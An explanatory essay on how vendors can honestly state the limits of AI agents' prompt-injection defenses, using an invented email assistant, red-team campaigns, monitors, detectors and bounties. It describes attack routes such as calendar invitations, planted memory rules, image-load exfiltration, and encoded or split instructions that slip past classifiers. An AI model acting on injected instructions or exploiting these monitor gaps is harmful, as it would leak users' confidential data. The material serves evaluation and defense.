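A vendor can make a true and useful claim about an agent's defenses without a complete taxonomy, as long as the claim states the conditions under which the result holds. The vendor usually knows most of these conditions already, such as the product version and the number of attempts, so stating them takes little work, though testing the claim against skilled attackers takes more.

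### What to put in the claim

The table uses the invented email assistant, with made-up results from a stronger test than the company's original 200 emails.

| Element | Example | What a reader may wrongly assume without it |
|---|---|---|
| System and version | Version 4.1, with the model and settings of 1 November 2026 | Next month's model is just as safe |
| Permissions | Reads the inbox, stores preferences and sends email; no browser or plugins | The result holds for an assistant that can browse |
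| Protected property | No outsider learns the contents of a confidential message | The assistant's summaries are accurate too |
| Taxonomy and version | The company's four classes, version 1, with its sorting rules | Four classes out of four means every attack |
| Attacker's access | Writes from an outside address, knows how the defenses work and sees the assistant's replies | Compromised colleagues are covered |
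| Attacker's budget | Ten emails per campaign, with time to revise between them | The attacker can keep trying |
| Result and uncertainty | Attackers won 2 of 300 campaigns (0.7%; 95% upper bound 2.1%) | The true rate is exactly 0.7% |
| Cost to normal use | 88 of 100 ordinary tasks completed, against 93 without the defenses | The defenses are free |
| Known exclusions | Trusted senders, attachments and false summaries | The testers tried everything |
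| Expiry date | 28 February 2027 | The result is permanent |
| Voiding events | A new model or tool, or a change to memory or trusted senders | Updates don't matter |

Vendors need both an expiry date and a list of voiding events because attackers can improve while the product stays the same.

A coverage claim should also describe the attacker's access in more detail than "no inside access". Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who can inspect the model's internal calculations, those who see the probabilities it gives to possible outputs, and those who see only the final output. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public challenge in which participants saw even less. They attacked a simulated email assistant without seeing anything it wrote, but after each attempt they learned which steps of the attack had worked, such as getting past the filter. A real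 attacker would rarely get that feedback, so a vendor that provides it in a test should disclose it.

### The email assistant's claim at three strengths

The company originally announced that it had covered all four classes of attack, with a success rate of 0%. It could replace that announcement without running any new tests:

> We sent version 4.1 of our assistant 200 emails from an outside address, 50 from each class in version 1 of our taxonomy. We wrote the emails before testing and sent each one once. The assistant did not forward the confidential message in any run. We did not test revised attacks, trusted senders, later sessions or ordinary tasks.

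The company needs only the emails, the sorting rules and the logs to support this claim. A critic could refute it by finding a leak that the scorer missed, or by showing that some of the emails don't belong to their stated class. The claim is weak because a theft the following week would not refute it.

A claim that the assistant resisted attackers within a budget needs people or programs that adapt:

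> In November 2026, six outside testers who knew how our defenses work each ran 50 campaigns against version 4.1. In each campaign, a tester could send ten emails, read the replies and revise. The tester won by learning a price from a confidential message before the end of the next session. Testers won 2 of 300 campaigns. The full report describes how much the defenses impair normal use and lists the exclusions and the events that void this result. This result expires on 28 February 2027.

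The upper bound of 2.1% assumes that the campaigns are independent, which is doubtful with only six testers. The company should therefore publish each tester's results. If one tester had both wins, that tester's success rate was 4%, with an upper bound of about 12%. A buyer who expects skilled attackers should use that tester's figures. If the company fixes the flaws behind the two wins, the result will no longer be valid.

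If another team followed the same rules and won 15 of 100 campaigns, that result would refute a claim about a success rate, but a single theft would not.

The company would have to redesign the assistant to get a guarantee. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) offers a machine-checked basis for one. It compares each agent that fixes a plan before reading any untrusted text with an imaginary twin. The twin follows the same plan under the same restrictions, but its model never obeys untrusted text. An agent is secure in this sense if an attacker can't use it to distinguish any two secrets that they couldn't distinguish using the twin.

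Dongol proves that an agent meets this definition if a monitor withdraws every tool an injection could call when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The proof holds however the attacker words the text. It does assume that each injection triggers a single tool call, and that the moments at which the model obeys don't depend on the secrets. The company could apply the result by withdrawing the assistant's ability to send email as soon as it opens a message from outside:

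> If the conditions below hold, an instruction in an outside email cannot make version 5.0 of the assistant send the user's data to anyone. We do not cover false summaries, deleted files or drafts that the user sends without checking. The assistant cannot send email in a session where it has read outside email.

The conditions come from seven assumptions that Dongol lists. For this assistant, they amount to the following:

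- Trusted software runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change a step.
- The model reaches tools and outside content only through the monitor, which decides on one request at a time.
- Outside text reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- Outsiders can't tell when the monitor refuses a request.
- Outsiders can't observe the assistant's internal steps. For example, showing the user a summary must not load an image from the attacker's server.
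- A new session clears everything the model kept from outside text.
- Outsiders can't write to any source that the assistant trusts, which rules out a calendar that accepts their invitations.

The current assistant does not meet the condition about new sessions because an attacker can plant a rule in its memory. To meet it, the company would have to switch memory off or treat everything stored there as outside text.

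One leak while all the conditions held would refute the guarantee. If a condition failed, the theorem would still be correct but would no longer protect the customer, so the company should take responsibility for the conditions it controls. It also has to measure how much the defense disrupts normal use, since Dongol's definition doesn't cover that.

Even the definition needs careful reading. Suppose an agent's normal job includes telling a stranger whether one guess at a secret code is right. If an injection makes it send the whole code, the agent is still secure under Dongol's basic definition, because for any two codes, normal use allows a guess that would tell them apart. Dongol gives a stricter definition for cases where this matters. A buyer who saw only "no leaks beyond normal use" would probably expect the stricter one.

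### A real example: aiAuthZ

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, July 2026) describes a gateway that runs on a separate machine from the agent. Before each tool call, the gateway checks which user sent the latest message and whether that user may take the action. A table in the paper maps eight classes of attack to categories from OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and Cisco, and names the control for each class. Kodathala writes that the mapping "claims coverage rather than completeness" and that each control works only in the way stated.

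This wording is better than most vendors', and the rest of the paper supports it with a threat model, assumptions and a long list of exclusions. The table also includes tampering with records, a class that Kodathala could not find in any of the three taxonomies.

A buyer could still misread the row for indirect prompt injection. The control listed there is identity binding, which prevents injected text from giving a stranger the owner's permissions. But when an email assistant reads a malicious email, it is usually because the owner asked it to, so it already has the owner's permissions. Kodathala explains in the threat model that only the rules on tool arguments and the limits on how often the agent can call a tool would then restrict the attack.

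In the headline result, attack success with the gateway fell to 0% for all 15 models tested, but this doesn't estimate how often attackers would fail. The attacks were eight fixed scenarios (four for one of the models), and each needed a tool that the policy reserved for the owner. The tests treated the caller as someone else, so the policy was bound to refuse, as Kodathala acknowledges. The result does show that the rule works as written, whichever model is used.

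On AgentDojo's banking tasks, none of the 20 attacks succeeded against either model even without a defense, so the gateway's 0% attack success rate there is weak evidence that it works. The gateway did block seven tool calls that would have helped the attacker. It also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%.

A more defensible summary would be that the gateway refused every owner-only action that the models attempted for a non-owner in these fixed scenarios, and that it limits attacks made with the owner's own permissions only through rules on arguments and frequency. The summary should also state that this holds only if the agent has no other route to the same tools. When Kodathala left two agents' built-in tools switched on, the model used those and never called the gateway. The claim still has no expiry date and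 no results against adaptive attackers. It also cites ATLAS only by year, which doesn't identify the version.

### Holding out classes of attack

A held-out test checks whether a defense works on classes of attack that its builders did not use. An assessor sets some classes aside before the builders start, then tests the finished defense on them.

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) describes a classifier trained to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. When Akhi held back a random tenth of the training prompts, the classifier labeled all of them correctly. Akhi then kept three whole types of attack out of training: encoded text, instructions split into pieces, and other languages. On a test set in which most attacks belonged to these types, the classifier's accuracy was 75.5%, compared with 66% for labeling every prompt malicious. It caught about 88% of the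 split instructions but only 18% of the encoded ones.

Adding just 24 encoded and split attacks to the training data raised accuracy on a related test from 66.7% to 96.5%, while more data of the old kinds made no consistent difference. This seems to support adding missing classes to a list, but it also made the classifier treat encoding itself as an attack. When Akhi tried harmless prompts that used encoded text, the share labeled correctly fell from 92% to 9%. Assessors therefore need to include harmless messages in the same unusual forms, or they will miss these false positives.

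Some held-out results are much better. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that caught an average of 99.98% of attacks from families left out of its training, with no false alarms. All four families were ways of extracting a hidden system prompt, so they may resemble one another more than encoded text resembles plain English. A held-out result means little unless the assessor describes how the held-out classes differ from the rest.

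Older research on image classifiers found that training against one attack can make a system worse against others. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to resist one kind of small distortion and tested them on six other kinds, including simulated fog and snow. A score of 100 meant that a classifier did as well as those trained against the attack being tested. As they trained against larger distortions, the score on the kind used in training rose from 72 to 88, but the average on the other six fell from 42 to 32.

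It can be hard to confirm that a defense's builders had not seen a class of attacks. A published detector from the company Protect AI caught all 300 encoded attacks in Akhi's test, which Akhi thinks is consistent with broader training data. The same detector caught only 37% of the injections in a public, human-written set. For testing, attacks written after the builders finish are safer to use than attacks already in circulation.

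### Bounties, open challenges and a record of misfits

A vendor can also pay independent teams to find attacks that fit no class. Microsoft ran a similar program in 2018, after Spectre and Meltdown, offering up to $250,000 for a new category of speculative execution attack but only up to $25,000 for an instance of a known one (Misner, *Speculative Execution Bounty Launch*, 2018). Google gives a smaller bonus for novelty in reports on its AI products. Multipliers for quality and novelty can raise the top reward from $20,000 to $30,000, according to heise's *Google*.

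A tenfold difference in payment gives researchers a strong reason to look for attacks outside the known classes. The vendor shouldn't be the only judge of what is new, because it would have to pay more for a new class. Two outside sorters could decide instead.

Open challenges bring in people the vendor would not have thought to hire. In the challenge that Abdelnabi and colleagues ran, 839 people registered and made 461,640 attempts, knowing how the defenses worked. About 29,000 distinct prompts made the assistant send the attacker's email, and about 3,000 of those also got past the defenses. After the main phase, the organizers strengthened the defenses, blocked paraphrases of earlier attacks and invited people to try again, which made participants look for new attacks.

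The researchers then had a language model sort successful attacks from the second phase into 12 families. Separately, they grouped all 208,095 distinct prompts by wording, and 92,615 of them (about 45%) did not fit any group. These were not necessarily new kinds of attack, since two people can use the same trick in very different words, and some submissions were not real attacks. To learn how often its taxonomy fails, a vendor needs people to judge each attack's mechanism.

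For each successful attack, the vendor can record the date, the class, who assigned it and whether the attack forced a change to the taxonomy. It can then publish a figure such as "4 of the last 60 successful attacks fit no class". As with the statistical estimates, a high share of attacks that fit no class is more informative than a low one.

### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a particular use. Engineers have long used such arguments for railways and nuclear plants. They break the main claim into smaller ones, explain why the smaller claims together support it, and attach evidence to each. They can also record reasons why a step might be wrong.

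For the claim that an outsider will rarely steal a confidential message from the email assistant, part of the case might look like this:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Recorded doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Outside text reaches the model only through messages, senders' names and attachments | An engineer's list of inputs, made from the code | The list is older than the calendar feature |
| Skilled attackers rarely win within ten emails | 2 wins in 300 campaigns | All six testers wrote in English |
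| An attacker can't send more than ten emails | A software limit on each sender | An attacker can open several accounts |
| Customers have the tested version | A comparison of versions and settings | The model's supplier may change it without notice |

Although no test failed, the doubt about attackers with several accounts is serious. An attacker with five accounts can send 50 emails, and the campaigns provide no evidence about attacks of that size. The company could set one combined limit for all unknown senders, test with 50 emails, or add attacks from several accounts to its exclusions. If the report had given only the 0.7%, readers would not have known about this choice.

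Vendors usually write the assurance case and want it to succeed, so they may record only the doubts they can answer. An outside reviewer should be able to add doubts that the vendor can't delete. The number of recorded doubts is a poor measure of quality, because a careful team will probably record more than a careless one.

### Revising the product and the method

Böhme argues that a successful attack should change the method that failed to prevent it, as well as the product. Suppose a customer reports that someone stole a message by putting instructions in a calendar invitation. Böhme's method has four steps, which the company could apply as follows:

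1. It starts with the assistant and its current way of testing it.
2. It accepts the theft as evidence against both.
3. It makes the assistant treat invitations as untrusted. It then works out why the tests missed the attack, and finds that an engineer had listed the inputs by hand before the calendar feature existed. From now on, software generates the list from the code for every release.
4. It looks for the next successful attack.

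If the company only added "calendar invitations" to its taxonomy, the next new feature could cause the same problem. Böhme recommends changing the method to handle the most general version of the attack, which here is any input added after the list is made.

Böhme proposes the same loop for proofs. After verifying the software, engineers attack the real system. If an attack works, they look for the mistake in the assumptions, the properties they proved or the proof tools. They correct it, fix the software and verify everything again. An assurance case may also need correcting if a successful attack shows that a step in its argument was wrong.

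The loop pauses when nobody can find another attack, which depends on how hard people look. Böhme describes a bounty as an economic guarantee because it shows how much the vendor would pay for an unreported flaw. An unclaimed reward is better evidence if it is large enough to attract skilled people and compete with other buyers. Brokers have paid $2.5 million to $3 million for a complete set of flaws that gives lasting control of a phone, so an unclaimed $5,000 reward for a similar attack would be very weak evidence that no such attack exists.

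### Length, disclosure and cost

Buyers may not read claims this long. Even specialists struggle with formal guarantees. Böhme mentions that Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher, needed a full week to understand one of seL4's proofs well enough to prepare two lectures on it. A vendor can put two or three sentences on the front page and the details after them, but the short version has to be true by itself. An advertisement could say, for example, "Attackers won 2 of 300 ten-email campaigns against version 4.1; trusted senders not tested."

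The details are useful even if few people read them, because insurers, large customers and journalists can check them for everyone else. Without such checks, buyers can't tell secure products from insecure ones, and Böhme cites an argument that this gives vendors an incentive to sell insecure ones.

A published exclusion such as "we did not test attachments" helps attackers somewhat by showing them where to start. But customers who read it can switch attachments off until someone has tested them, and a determined attacker would probably try attachments anyway. Böhme argues that secrecy mainly discourages the honest researchers who would have reported a flaw. In the earlier experiments, hiding MELON's design protected it only a little.

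Abdelnabi and colleagues explained how each defense worked but withheld the system prompt, the exact markers around untrusted text and the names of the tools. Vendors can reasonably do the same and keep working attacks private until they have fixed the flaws, but they should still publish how many attacks succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues note that large-scale testing by people is expensive, and they found no common procedure for evaluating the defenses they attacked. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) likewise finds that studies of defenses use different agents, attacks and definitions of success, so a buyer often can't compare two results.

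A standards body could fix the test conditions and let testers write their own attacks. The conditions would include the attacker's access and goal, the number of emails, the feedback after each one, the ordinary tasks and the way to report results. Fixing the attacks too would make results easier to compare, but vendors would soon build defenses against that set. Two teams may still get different results because one is more skilled, so the standard could also have each team attack a common reference agent. If one team beats the reference agent in 40% of campaigns and another in 5%, buyers know that a clean result from the second team is weaker evidence than one from the first.

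Small vendors could start with the claim about fixed tests, which costs little to support, and pay for adaptive testing when an agent can send money or private data. If they can't afford adaptive testing, they can still limit their claim to the fixed tests.
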